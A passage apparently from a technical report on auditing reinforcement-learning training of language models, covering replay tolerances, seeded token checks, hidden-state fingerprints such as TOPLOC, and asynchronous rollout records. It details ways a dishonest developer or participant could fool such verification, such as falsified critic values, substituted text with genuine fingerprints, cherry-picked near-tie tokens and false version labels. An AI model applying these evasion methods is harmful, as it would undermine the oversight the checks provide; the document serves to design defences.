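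If the verifier did not check the critic's predictions, the prover could falsify them to set the advantages. If a rollout earns a reward of 1 and the critic predicted 0.4, the advantage is +0.6. If the prover instead reports a prediction of 1.4, the advantage is −0.4, and training makes a successful rollout less likely even though the recorded reward is true.

### Scores and responses that nobody can recompute

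Human labels usually affect the policy indirectly, as training data for a reward model. They exist before the reinforcement learning starts, so the prover can commit to them in advance, along with the raters' signatures. The verifier can test the judgements by having other people relabel a sample. If two honest raters would choose the same answer from a pair 75 per cent of the time, and the prover reversed a tenth of the labels, agreement would fall to 70 per cent. In a sample of about 700 pairs, that drop would be three standard errors. This test would expose a large distortion but not a few dozen false labels on one sensitive topic. The verifier would also have to measure the normal rate of agreement on labels that the prover had never handled.

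A prover may also buy scores from another company's judge model through an interface that doesn't expose the weights. Neither side can rerun that model after the company changes or withdraws it. The company could attest to the scores by signing each request and response along with the model version. While that version remains available, the verifier can resubmit a sample of requests, though the scores may vary if the judge's output is random. A prover who expects an audit could avoid losing access to the judge by using one with published weights.

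Responses from tools and websites enter the loss only as context. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) leaves retrieved text out of both the main loss and the drift penalty, because otherwise the policy would learn to predict text it did not generate. Once the prover records a response, a verifier can replay the update without sending the request again, although the response still needs an independent signature.

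The mask that separates the policy's text from tool output also needs checking. If a prover put a document into a tool's response and marked it as the policy's own writing, a positive advantage would train the policy to reproduce it. A check on whether the policy generated the tokens should catch this. Falsely marking the policy's text as tool output would exclude that text from both the loss and the check.

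### The extensions that the zero-knowledge proposal lists

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues include reinforcement learning among 13 open problems and list five extensions that it would need:

- **Sampling seeds:** the prover adds a seed for each rollout, and settings such as the temperature, to its committed description of the training procedure.
- **Rollouts:** a committed policy and seed determine the sampled text, so the proof can establish that the stored rollouts match.
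- **Reference policy:** the description refers to a commitment for the frozen copy, typically the last checkpoint before reinforcement learning, which the pretraining proofs already cover.
- **Rewards:** a fixed rule goes into the description itself, while a trained reward model has a separate commitment from its own training run.
- **Clipping:** for each token it samples, the proof checks whether the probability ratio was within the bounds.

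They recommend starting with rule-based rewards for mathematics and code, like those used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, because such rewards need no chain of proofs for a reward model. They expect all of this to extend their protocol without a redesign, but they have not built it.

The list has no entries for critics, human labels, judge models accessed through an external API, or tool responses. GRPO on mathematics problems with a fixed scoring rule uses none of these, so it is a sensible first target. For agents that browse the web or use live services, the transcript would have to cover at least tool responses.

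### How small the updates are

With all the inputs fixed, the verifier can replay the update, but the result is informative only if the step is large compared with the tolerance.

Miahi and Belilovsky measured these movements so that they could send less data between the machines that train a model and those that generate its rollouts. They trained five language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters for 400 steps of GRPO, at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. Training software commonly keeps a 32-bit master copy of each weight for the optimizer and rounds it to a 16-bit format called BF16 to run the model. After a typical step, about 99 per cent of the BF16 weights had not changed at all. Over 32 steps, about 97 per cent or more stayed the same.

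About 99 per cent of the gradient entries were non-zero, but the resulting weight changes disappeared in rounding to BF16. A change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size does not alter the BF16 copy unless the master copy is already close to a rounding boundary. For a weight of 0.01, a common size in these models, that threshold is about 4 × 10⁻⁵. The Adam optimizer typically moves a weight by about the learning rate, here 3 × 10⁻⁶, so the BF16 copy changes only after about 13 steps in the same direction. The master copy keeps the small changes in the meantime.

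### Whether a pretraining tolerance would still work

According to Miahi and Belilovsky, learning rates for pretraining are 100 to 1,000 times those for reinforcement learning. If each of a model's 1 billion weights moves by the learning rate at every step, a reinforcement learning step with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ has a length of √(10⁹) × 3 × 10⁻⁶, or about 0.095. A pretraining step with a learning rate 100 times higher has a length of about 9.5. A fixed tolerance is therefore 100 times as large relative to the reinforcement learning step as it is relative to the pretraining step.

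If the verifier set its tolerance at 0.28, which is 3 per cent of a pretraining step, it would accept a prover who skipped the reinforcement learning step and left the weights unchanged, because the replay would differ from the record by only 0.095. It would also accept a step of the same length in the opposite direction, where the difference would be 0.19. A fixed tolerance from pretraining therefore cannot distinguish a true update from a false one here.

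The scaled tolerance of Fang and colleagues, which shrinks with the update, would reject both. It must still allow for hardware noise, which Adam may make worse. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's recent typical size, so a weight with a tiny gradient can move as far as one with a large gradient. If a weight's gradient is mostly rounding noise, that noise could determine the direction of a full-sized step. Miahi and Belilovsky did not compare honest replays on different hardware, so their results do not show how often this would happen.

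Saving checkpoints in 16 bits, as Jia and colleagues did, would make the problem worse. In a reinforcement learning run, BF16 checkpoints one step apart would be identical in about 99 per cent of their entries, so a model left unchanged would match the next checkpoint just as well as one that had been trained. To replay an update, the verifier needs the 32-bit master weights and the optimizer's state.

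The BF16 weights are still useful for checking rollouts because they generated the text. Few of them change in each update, so storing only the changes takes little space. In a live run with 7-billion-parameter models, Miahi and Belilovsky sent only the changed values, which averaged 108 MB per update instead of 14 GB, and the receiving machines rebuilt the weights exactly. At that size, 400 versions of the model would take up about 43 GB instead of 5.6 TB.

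### Comparing gradients instead of weights

Since the gradients are dense even when the weights hardly change, a verifier could compare gradients. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) do this in *OVIG* for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model on a fixed dataset. They run the declared training on different graphics cards, measure how much the gradients differ, and set limits for several percentiles of the differences, because a single overall distance could hide a large error in a few weights. Comparing gradients instead of weights also helps because operations such as gradient clipping can shrink an error before it reaches the weights.

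In tests on language, image-recognition and image-generation models, honest segments failed less than 0.5 per cent of the time when the settings matched those used for calibration. No attack succeeded, even with 2,000 steps between saved checkpoints. Proof-of-learning's weight comparison let some attacks through even with one step between checkpoints.

The limits Su and colleagues use might not carry over to reinforcement learning. They calibrate them in a short early run, because honest differences in their experiments were largest at the start and then declined. In reinforcement learning, the size of the gradient also depends on how many prompts produced both good and bad rollouts. A limit calibrated on an early batch with many such prompts could be too loose for a later batch with few.

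Another reason to check gradients is that Adam's updates depend on earlier steps. With the settings that Miahi and Belilovsky used, only a tenth of the running average that determines the step's direction comes from the current batch. If every advantage in a batch is zero and there is no drift penalty, the gradient is zero, but the weights still move about 90 per cent as far as they did in the previous step. This movement looks normal but contains no information about the batch. Comparing gradients at least shows that the batch contributed nothing. The verifier also has to check the optimizer's state, because a false state could produce a false update from a correct gradient. Su and colleagues exclude attacks on that state from their analysis.

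Neither comparison is a good way to find a single false reward. The main experiments of Miahi and Belilovsky used 32 prompts with 16 rollouts each, so changing one reward would affect the advantages of only 16 of the 512 rollouts. The change in the gradient might be hard to tell from noise. A verifier who reruns a fixed scoring rule on that rollout, however, would find the false reward immediately.

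## Checking that recorded rollouts came from the declared model

The verifier can recompute advantages from the rewards with simple arithmetic, but it has to run the model to check the text of a rollout. It loads the declared checkpoint and either regenerates the text or tests whether the recorded text is consistent with what the model would have written.

### Why the same seed can give different text

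A language model generates text one token at a time. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling software uses these scores and some random numbers to pick a token. With the same random numbers, the choice can change only if the scores change.

The scores do change slightly from run to run, because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that this happens mainly because inference servers process requests in batches of varying size. The kernels (the small programs that run each operation on the chip) divide their sums differently for different batch sizes, so the same request can get different scores depending on how many other requests the server is handling. The post rejects the common explanation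 that the main cause is the unpredictable order in which a chip's parallel threads finish. It adds that servers running on CPUs or TPUs have the same batch-size problem (quoted in Willison, 2025).

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out that other requests in the same batch can affect which sub-networks a token reaches.

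When two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny numerical difference can change which one is chosen and all the text after it. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B, an open model. After "The problem states", the sampling software chose "that", while the training software, using the same weights, gave the highest score to a colon and a line break. Karvonen and colleagues also cite a test in which Thinking Machines gave a much larger Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times, always took the top-scoring token, and got 80 different answers.

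Suppose noise has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing any given token. A rollout of n tokens then repeats exactly with probability $(1 - 0.0001)^n$. This probability is 90 per cent for 1,000 tokens, 37 per cent for 10,000 and about 0.005 per cent for 100,000. A verifier who required an exact match would reject nearly two-thirds of honest 10,000-token rollouts.

### Repeating the text exactly

One remedy is to remove the noise with batch-invariant kernels, which divide each sum the same way whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines published a set of these kernels and used them to run Qwen3-8B deterministically on vLLM, a widely used inference engine.

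LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic version of another engine, SGLang, built on these kernels. Its developers ran several tests of 50 trials each, placing the same prompt in different batches. The ordinary engine produced up to 18 different outputs in a test, while the deterministic version produced only one in each test. The deterministic version also derives its random numbers from a seed for each request, so the result holds for random sampling as well as for always choosing the top token.

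Fixing the order of the sums makes generation slower, because the kernels can no longer adapt to the batch. In September 2025, LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34 per cent with its two faster attention libraries, compared with 61.5 per cent in the Thinking Machines post. LMSYS hoped to reduce this to below 20 per cent. When it also used deterministic training kernels, two GRPO runs on Qwen3-8B gave identical training curves. At that time, the method supported only dense models split over at most two GPUs.

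VeXact, the rollout engine introduced in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, later closed part of this gap. It includes batch-invariant kernels for mixture-of-experts models and gives every token bit-for-bit the same probability as the training software does. Because the training software calculates the probabilities for a whole rollout at once, a verifier could presumably use that software to check recorded probabilities for exact equality without generating the text again. VeXact was developed to study unstable training, not for audits.

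Batch-invariant kernels give exact agreement only if the prover and verifier use the same software on the same type of chip. Karvonen and colleagues expect that statistical tests will remain necessary because real deployments mix chips and inference engines.

### Testing each recorded token in one pass

The other remedy is to accept some noise but stop it from compounding. The verifier feeds the prompt and the recorded tokens into the model, which computes the scores for every position in one pass. The scores at each position depend on the recorded text before it, so if noise changes the preferred token at position 500, position 501 is unaffected. In the example above, the verifier would expect about one mismatch in a 10,000-token rollout instead of a completely different ending. The pass is also faster than generation because the chip processes all the positions in parallel.

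The scores show how likely each recorded token was, but a likely token is not necessarily the one that the sampler drew. To check that, the verifier needs the sampler's random numbers. Many engines, including vLLM, add random noise to the scores and take the largest sum:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \, (\ell_i + T g_i)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. The noise $g_i$ follows the Gumbel distribution and can be computed as −log(−log u), where u is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With this noise, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model assigns it at temperature T. The output looks random to anyone without the seed, but the seed determines the noise, and the noise and scores together determine the token.

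Suppose the policy gives 56 a score of 2.0 and 54 a score of 1.5, with a temperature of 1. If the seed produces noise of 0.1 for 56 and 0.9 for 54, the sums are 2.1 and 2.4, so the sampler outputs 54. A verifier whose chip computes scores of 2.01 and 1.49 gets sums of 2.11 and 2.39, which also give 54. If the prover had recorded 56, the verifier would find that its sum was 0.28 lower than the sum for 54, far more than the rounding error in this example could explain.

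Token-DiFR, one of two tests that Karvonen and colleagues developed, measures this shortfall, which is zero when the recorded token is the one the verifier would have drawn. The verifier caps extreme values, averages the shortfall over many tokens and compares the result with averages from runs it knows to be honest.

They tried it on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, collecting about a million tokens for each configuration. Honest runs on different chips agreed with the verifier on more than 98 per cent of tokens, and where they disagreed, there were usually only two or three candidate tokens. The table shows how many tokens the test needed to tell a faulty configuration from a mixture of honest ones, with false alarms limited to 1 per cent.

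| Fault | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B (dense) | Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 100–500 tokens | A few thousand |
| Wrong seed | 100–500 tokens | A few thousand |
| Memory of earlier tokens stored in 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 tokens | Detected |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | At most a few thousand | Not reliably detected |

The verifier could detect all of these faults in all three models with a few thousand tokens when it used the same chip type, engine and division of work among cards as the prover.

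A verifier without the seed can still calculate how probable the recorded tokens were on average under the declared model. For some faults, this test needs five to ten times as many tokens as a test that uses the seed, and it is easy to fool. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a compressed model until its average matched the honest model's. The averaging test then did little better than chance, while the test that uses the seed still worked.

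The seed makes it very hard to pass off text from another source as the policy's own. Even if the policy gives each token of such a text a probability as high as 0.8, the chance that the seeded sampler would have produced 100 of them in a row is $0.8^{100}$, or about 2 in 10 billion. Allowing two mismatches for noise raises the chance to about 7 in 100 million. This assumes that the verifier supplies the seed, because a prover who chose it could search for one that would produce the text.

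The seeded test also requires the verifier to know exactly how the prover's sampler works. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common technique that speeds up generation by having a small model draft tokens for the large one to accept or reject. They propose a method for checking it, but each version of the technique would need a separate algorithm.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

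Before a language model computes the scores, it represents each position as a list of several thousand numbers, the hidden state. These numbers contain much more information than the output token, and several methods have the prover save a short fingerprint of them during generation. The verifier recomputes the hidden states in one pass and compares fingerprints.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses the 128 largest values in the last hidden state, because rounding affects large values less than small ones. Every 32 tokens, the prover encodes these values and their positions as the coefficients of a polynomial. Each encoding takes 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space the full hidden states would need.

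A computer stores a floating-point number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The verifier counts how many of the 128 exponents differ and, where they agree, how far apart the mantissas are. For 16-bit arithmetic, it rejects a fingerprint with more than 38 different exponents. The measurements were well away from this limit on both sides:

| What the prover did | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
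|---|---|
| Followed the declared setup on another type or number of chips | At most 20 |
| Followed the declared setup with other attention software | At most 28 |
| Secretly told the model to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Secretly told the model to avoid homelessness and poverty | At least 74 |
| Secretly told the model to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| Used a different model | At least 125 |

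TOPLOC made no mistakes in these experiments, which covered four models. But Ong and colleagues set its limits after examining the errors of honest runs, so the perfect score is not an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate. They say that slight changes from fine-tuning are much harder to detect. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's fixed limits did not work for subtle faults such as compressed weights. Their fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the hidden state by a random matrix to shrink it to a few numbers, then measures the distance between the recorded and recomputed results. It detected 4-bit weights after two tokens.

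These fingerprints all show that the declared model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A cheat can generate text with a small model, pass it through the declared model and save genuine fingerprints. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC cannot detect this. Cheating this way saves less money for a company that sells access to a model, because it must still run the expensive model over every token. A developer under investigation already has the declared model and may not care about the extra computation. It could attach genuine fingerprints to text from any source, so a verifier who suspects the developer also needs the seeded test.

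### Two training runs that checked their rollouts

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports the use of TOPLOC in training a language model of the same name with 32 billion parameters. Volunteers around the world generated the rollouts on their own machines, while the organisers ran the training on machines they trusted. Making the fingerprints slowed generation by only about 1 per cent.

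Because fingerprints do not cover sampling, Jaghouar and colleagues added further checks:

- **Token probabilities.** If a small model wrote the text, the large model gives many of its tokens a probability near zero. The validator looks for this second cluster next to the usual one near 1.
- **Endings.** Volunteers could save effort by stopping early. A rollout must reach the maximum length or end with the model's end marker, and the marker's probability must be above 0.1.
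- **Prompts.** A formula determines which prompts each volunteer receives, based on the volunteer's address, the training step and the number of earlier submissions. This prevents volunteers from choosing easy ones.
- **Rewards and advantages.** Reported values must fall within set limits.

The rule on endings would reject some honest rollouts, since a sampler sometimes draws an end marker with a probability below 0.1. If the organisers discarded these rollouts, the training data would contain slightly fewer unlikely endings than the policy produces.

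Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a similar network, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and paid participants according to how many valid rollouts they submitted. Its fingerprint, the grail proof, uses 4 bytes per token. The participant selects the 32 largest values of the hidden state, sorts them into 16 size classes for each sign, multiplies them by random integers and adds up the results. The validator repeats this calculation at 16 positions and allows its result to differ from the participant's by up to about 100 at each.

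The sum can take 121,921 values, of which about 201 would pass, so a random guess has a 0.16 per cent chance of passing at one position. Templar Research calculates that passing at all 16 positions by guessing is as hard as breaking a 148-bit key. This assumes that all sums are equally likely, but sums of random terms cluster around zero. A cheat who guessed values near zero would therefore do better, although the chance of passing would still be negligible.

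Participants cheated in two ways, both of which produced genuine fingerprints. Some generated text with a smaller model and then ran the correct model over it to compute the fingerprints. Others put the answer in the first few tokens of a rollout, so the model didn't need to reason and wrote much shorter solutions.

Templar Research responded by examining the probabilities the correct model assigns to the recorded tokens. The best indicator was the 10th percentile, the value that a tenth of the probabilities fall below. The validator calculates it over the whole rollout to catch a different model, and separately over the beginning to catch inserted answers. This test sometimes flags honest rollouts, so the network bans a participant only if a large share of its sampled rollouts fail. A single failed grail proof brings a ban of about two hours, because Templar Research considers false alarms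 from that proof practically non-existent. It reports no measured error rates for either test.

Both networks test the overall pattern of probabilities instead of checking each token against a seed, so a cheat could pass by producing text with a suitable pattern. The networks also protect an honest trainer from dishonest volunteers, whereas in a regulatory audit the trainer itself is under suspicion. The trainer also controls the prompts, the weights and the software that a network's organisers would use to catch a cheat.

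### Different probabilities from the same weights

The program that generates rollouts and the program that trains on them assign somewhat different probabilities to the same tokens, even with identical weights. In a GRPO run on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* found that the average difference was small, but the largest differences in log probability were close to 1. A difference of 1 means that one program assigns a token about 2.7 times the probability that the other does.

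The problem is worse for mixture-of-experts models. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, traced many of the extreme differences to cases where the two programs sent a token through different sub-networks. In a dense model, the differences stayed close to zero, small enough for rounding to explain.

They also show that the ratio of the two probabilities is a misleading measure. Let p be the training software's probability for a token and q the sampling software's. Yu and colleagues compare the log-odds instead:

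$$\varepsilon = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}, \qquad \frac{p}{q} = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

The same disagreement between the programs, ε = 1, gives a ratio of 1.86 for a token with p = 0.5 but only 1.02 for a token with p = 0.99. In the reported measurements, the typical size of ε hardly depended on how confident the model was. A verifier that compares recorded probabilities with recomputed ones should therefore probably set its tolerance on ε, because a fixed limit on the ratio would mostly flag uncertain tokens and miss large errors in confident ones.

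Even with a good measure, a few tokens can dominate an average. In one mixture-of-experts model after reinforcement learning, $e^\varepsilon$ averaged about 7, and its square averaged about 9 million. A verifier that averages such values without capping them might reject an honest batch because of a single token.

The mismatch can also ruin training, so developers have their own reasons to make the two programs agree, which would let verifiers use tighter tolerances. In an experiment with VeXact and a mixture-of-experts model, the run with ordinary sampling software got worse after 280 steps, and its average reward fell from 0.57 to 0.26. The run with identical probabilities kept improving and reached 0.75. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles with a sampler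 that used 8-bit weights. The model solved 26 per cent of the test puzzles without a correction for the mismatch and 46.5 per cent with one, the same as when the sampler used ordinary precision.

Until they do, the verifier should test the sampled tokens with the sampling software and replay the update with the training software. Using one program for both checks could hide substitutions. When Karvonen and colleagues ran their mixture-of-experts model on Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, honest runs differed from the vLLM reference about as much as runs with an 8-bit key-value cache did. A tolerance wide enough to accept honest runs from both programs would also have accepted the 8-bit cache.

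Li and colleagues also list differences that come from record-keeping. Some samplers draw only from the most likely tokens, so the logged probability may not be the one used for sampling. Converting text back into tokens can split it differently, which gives the trainer a different sequence from the one the policy generated. The prover should therefore store the original token IDs and all the sampler settings, not just the text.

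If a recorded probability differs from the verifier's value, the cause may be noise or the wrong checkpoint. Li and colleagues separate the two by evaluating the training software at the weights that the sampler used:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta}{q} = \underbrace{\log\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{change in weights}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q}}_{\text{difference in software}}$$

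Here $p_\theta$ is the training software's probability with the current weights, and $p_{\text{old}}$ is its probability with the sampler's weights. In their experiments, the software term stayed about the same throughout training. A verifier could measure this term on rollouts of known origin and treat a larger difference as a sign that another checkpoint generated the text.

### What a passed check establishes

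If a rollout passes the seeded test, its tokens are consistent with the declared checkpoint, prompt and seed. The test does not show that the prover reported every rollout it drew, so the verifier must check that separately.

The tolerance also leaves the prover some choice over the text, even if the verifier assigns the seed. If honest runs disagree with the verifier on 2 per cent of tokens, a 10,000-token rollout has about 200 positions where noise could have produced another token. A prover could choose the other token at one of them, generate a new continuation and keep whichever version it preferred. The new version would contain about one more mismatch than usual, which the verifier would not notice among 200. If this gave the prover the equivalent of 20 independent attempts, a policy that solves a task 5 per cent of the time would appear to solve it 64 per cent of the time. This attack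 is inferred from the published match rates and has not been tested.

It is also hard to tell which of two neighbouring checkpoints produced a rollout. Miahi and Belilovsky found that a typical reinforcement learning step changes only about 1 per cent of the 16-bit weights, which are the weights the sampler uses. Suppose that one step changes the seeded choice for 1 token in 1,000, while noise changes it for 2 in 100. If the prover used the previous checkpoint, the share of mismatches would rise from 2 per cent to about 2.1 per cent, and the verifier would need around 180,000 tokens for that rise to reach three standard errors. Even then, a different type of chip might cause a larger rise in an honest run. The check can therefore support a claim that the rollouts came from roughly the declared stage of training, but it may not show that they were exactly on-policy.

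If the verifier could repeat the computation exactly, the prover would have no near-ties to exploit, and neighbouring checkpoints would be much easier to tell apart. In the same example, a 10,000-token rollout would contain about ten tokens on which the previous checkpoint would have chosen differently, and any one of them would be enough to reveal the wrong checkpoint.

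## Runs in which rollouts and updates are made at different times and places

The token checks assume that a single checkpoint generated the whole rollout. In many large runs this is false, because some machines generate text while others train, and the generating machines may switch to new weights in the middle of a rollout.

### Generating and training at the same time

In a synchronous run, the policy finishes a batch of rollouts before the optimizer updates the weights. Reasoning models may write a few hundred tokens for one prompt and tens of thousands for another, so most GPUs sit idle until the longest rollout ends.

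An asynchronous run divides the GPUs into two groups. One group generates rollouts continuously and puts the finished ones in a buffer. The other trains on a batch as soon as the buffer holds enough rollouts, then sends the new weights to the first group. The weights have usually changed by the time the trainer uses a rollout. *Staleness*, or policy lag, is the number of updates between the weights that sampled a token and the weights being trained.

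*AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) interrupts unfinished rollouts when new weights arrive, loads the weights and continues each rollout from where it stopped. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) also replaces weights mid-rollout, and Meta's *LlamaRL* (2025) splits long rollouts into pieces and completes them in later iterations. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) replaced weights mid-rollout to train *INTELLECT-3*, a model with 106 billion parameters, on 60 servers with eight GPUs each. Of these servers, 44 generated rollouts and 16 trained the model.

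| System | Staleness | Speed-up | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AReaL | At most 4 updates for code, 8 for mathematics | 1.6–2.8 times its own synchronous version | From 0.2 points lower to 1.4 points higher than the synchronous version |
| PipelineRL | Up to about 50 updates for the oldest tokens | About 2 times a conventional run | Similar to published models trained from the same base |
| LlamaRL | One or more updates | Up to 10.7 times DeepSpeed-Chat, an older synchronous system | Negligible loss with corrections, according to Meta |
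| INTELLECT-3 | Discards rollouts that more than 8 versions wrote | More than 2 times the same system without mid-rollout updates | Benchmark scores still rising when training ended |

LlamaRL's figure is for a 405-billion-parameter model and includes gains from other improvements, such as faster weight transfer, so it overstates the benefit of asynchrony alone. Fu and colleagues ran each configuration once, so one-point differences in their scores mean little.

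*Motif 3* (2026) limits staleness to one update, and *DORA* (2026) limits it to three. In DORA's logs, fresh rollouts solved 58.9 per cent of problems and rollouts one update old solved 55.6 per cent, but the gap disappeared among problems of similar difficulty. Hard problems take longer to answer, so an update is more likely to arrive before the rollout ends. A staleness limit therefore tends to remove long rollouts on hard problems, and the transcript should include the discarded rollouts.

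*ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) moves the whole agent rollout, including tools and scoring, to a separate service that the trainer contacts over HTTP. The trainer can cancel unfinished rollouts that have become too old. A transcript of such a run has to combine the logs of both systems and list the cancelled rollouts. Otherwise, a prover could secretly cancel rollouts it didn't want.

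### A run without a single sequence of steps

With a staleness limit of η updates, the earlier formula for a reinforcement learning batch, $B_t = G(W_t, x_t, z_t)$, becomes

$$B_t = G(W_{t-\eta}, \dots, W_t,\ x_t,\ z_t,\ o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the order of events: which rollouts finished first, and how far each had got when new weights arrived.

The order in which rollouts enter training batches depends on timing. If a slow connection delays one rollout by a second, it may miss its batch and go into the next. The update then produces different weights, which generate different rollouts. Batch-invariant kernels don't prevent this, because they make the arithmetic repeatable but not the timing. Two honest runs with the same seeds, code and hardware can therefore produce different models.

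### One rollout under four versions of the weights

Suppose a policy generates a 30,000-token rollout while the trainer publishes three updates. The finished rollout then waits in the buffer for two more updates, and the trainer uses it at version 105.

| Tokens | Version that sampled them | Updates during generation | Updates while waiting | Staleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9,000 | 100 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
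| 9,001–17,500 | 101 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 17,501–26,000 | 102 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 26,001–30,000 | 103 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The average staleness is 3.75 updates. To check the rollout, a verifier needs the usual prompt, token IDs, sampler settings and tool responses, and also:

- the position at which each version took over, and a hash of that version;
- the probability that the sampler gave each token at the time;
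- the random seed, and how the sampler continued its random numbers after each pause;
- the machine and software that generated each segment, if the rollout moved between machines;
- what the system did with its key-value cache at each change of weights;
- the batch in which the trainer used the rollout, and the trainer's version at that point.

The key-value cache stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, so the model doesn't have to process them again for each new token. AReaL discards the cache after an update and recomputes it with the new weights. The verifier can do the same by running version 100 over the first 9,000 tokens, version 101 over the first 17,500, and so on, using only the scores for each version's own segment. It then processes 82,500 tokens in total instead of 30,000.

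PipelineRL and Motif 3 keep the old cache, so version 102 generates token 20,000 using intermediate results from versions 100 and 101. The verifier has to process each segment with its own weights and pass the cache on to the next version, which takes only 30,000 tokens of computation. Piché and colleagues found that keeping the cache moved the output distribution only slightly further from that of the current policy than recomputing the cache did. The difference might be small enough to pass a statistical test, but a verifier who expects exact agreement must handle the cache the same way the prover did.

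*Motif 3* describes one version tag per rollout, although weights can change during generation. One tag is enough to enforce a limit on age, but a verifier cannot determine from it which weights to use for each token. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a design that avoids this problem by having each generating machine finish its current minibatch before it loads new weights.

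### Importance weights and truncation

To correct for staleness, the trainer multiplies each token's contribution by an importance weight. The weight is the probability ratio from the PPO loss, where the old policy is the version that sampled the token.

Suppose the old version answers "What is 7 × 8?" with 56 half the time and 54 the other half, while the current version gives 56 in 60 per cent of cases and 54 in the rest. A hundred old rollouts contain about 50 of each answer. Weighting each 56 by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and each 54 by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 makes them count as about 60 and 40, the proportions that the current version would have produced.

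Some weights are so large that a few tokens could dominate the update. For example, a token whose probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.20 would count 20 times. Truncation caps the weights, which makes the gradient less noisy but biases it, because tokens above the cap count for too little. PipelineRL uses a cap of 5, and *LlamaRL* recommends one between 2 and 10. Senghaas and colleagues instead drop every token whose weight is below 0.5 or above 5, and drop the whole rollout if any of its weights is below 0.00001.

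AReaL splits the weight into two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{behav}}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{behav}}} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{behav}}$ is the policy that sampled the token, $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ is the policy just before the current training step, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training. The system clips only the second factor. The new policy then has to stay close to a recent version, whereas ordinary PPO would hold it close to the old one. Fu and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 29.3 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition before reinforcement learning:

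| Maximum staleness | Score with ordinary PPO | Score with the split weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 42.0 | – |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

The correction clearly matters, although the very low score at a staleness of 4 may partly be chance.

### Checking the version label

A prover could record genuine tokens with a false version label. Suppose version 100 sampled a token with probability 0.20, and version 103 would have given it 0.30. If its current probability is 0.36, the correct importance weight is 1.8. If the prover labels the token "103" and records 0.30, the weight falls to 1.2, and the token counts a third less. False labels would also let a prover pass off old rollouts as fresh ones.

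The verifier can recompute a segment's recorded probabilities with the model version given in its label, but neighbouring versions differ in so few 16-bit weights that a segment of 8,500 tokens may be too short to show which version generated it. The verifier would then have to pool many segments with the same label or use exact arithmetic. For the same reason, if a label is wrong by one version, the weights of the labelled version usually differ very little from those that were used.

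The prover could also try loading the new weights at several different points in a rollout and keep the continuation it preferred. A generating machine normally adds one token to every unfinished rollout at each step, so all the rollouts in progress between two changes of weights should grow by about the same number of tokens. A verifier could look for a rollout whose growth doesn't match the others. This attack and the check are inferences from how the systems work, not published results.

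### Three ways to record the run

The designs below are also inferences, except where they refer to a working system.

**Log the order of events and replay it.** The prover records when each rollout starts and finishes, when each machine changes weights, and which rollouts enter each batch. The verifier follows this order and ignores its own machines' timing. Fixed scheduling rules limit the prover's freedom to invent a convenient order. AReaL, for example, uses each rollout once, gives priority to the oldest, and starts new ones only while

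$$\lfloor (N_r - 1)/B \rfloor \le i + \eta$$

where $N_r$ is the number of rollouts so far, including the new one, B is the batch size, i is the current version and η is the staleness limit. With B = 512 and η = 8, the system may have started at most 55,808 rollouts at version 100, which a verifier can check by counting.

The prover could still report false finishing times. But generation and training run on separate machines, so weights and rollouts have to cross the network. A device on the cables, like the one Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose for pretraining, could independently record the order in which they cross.

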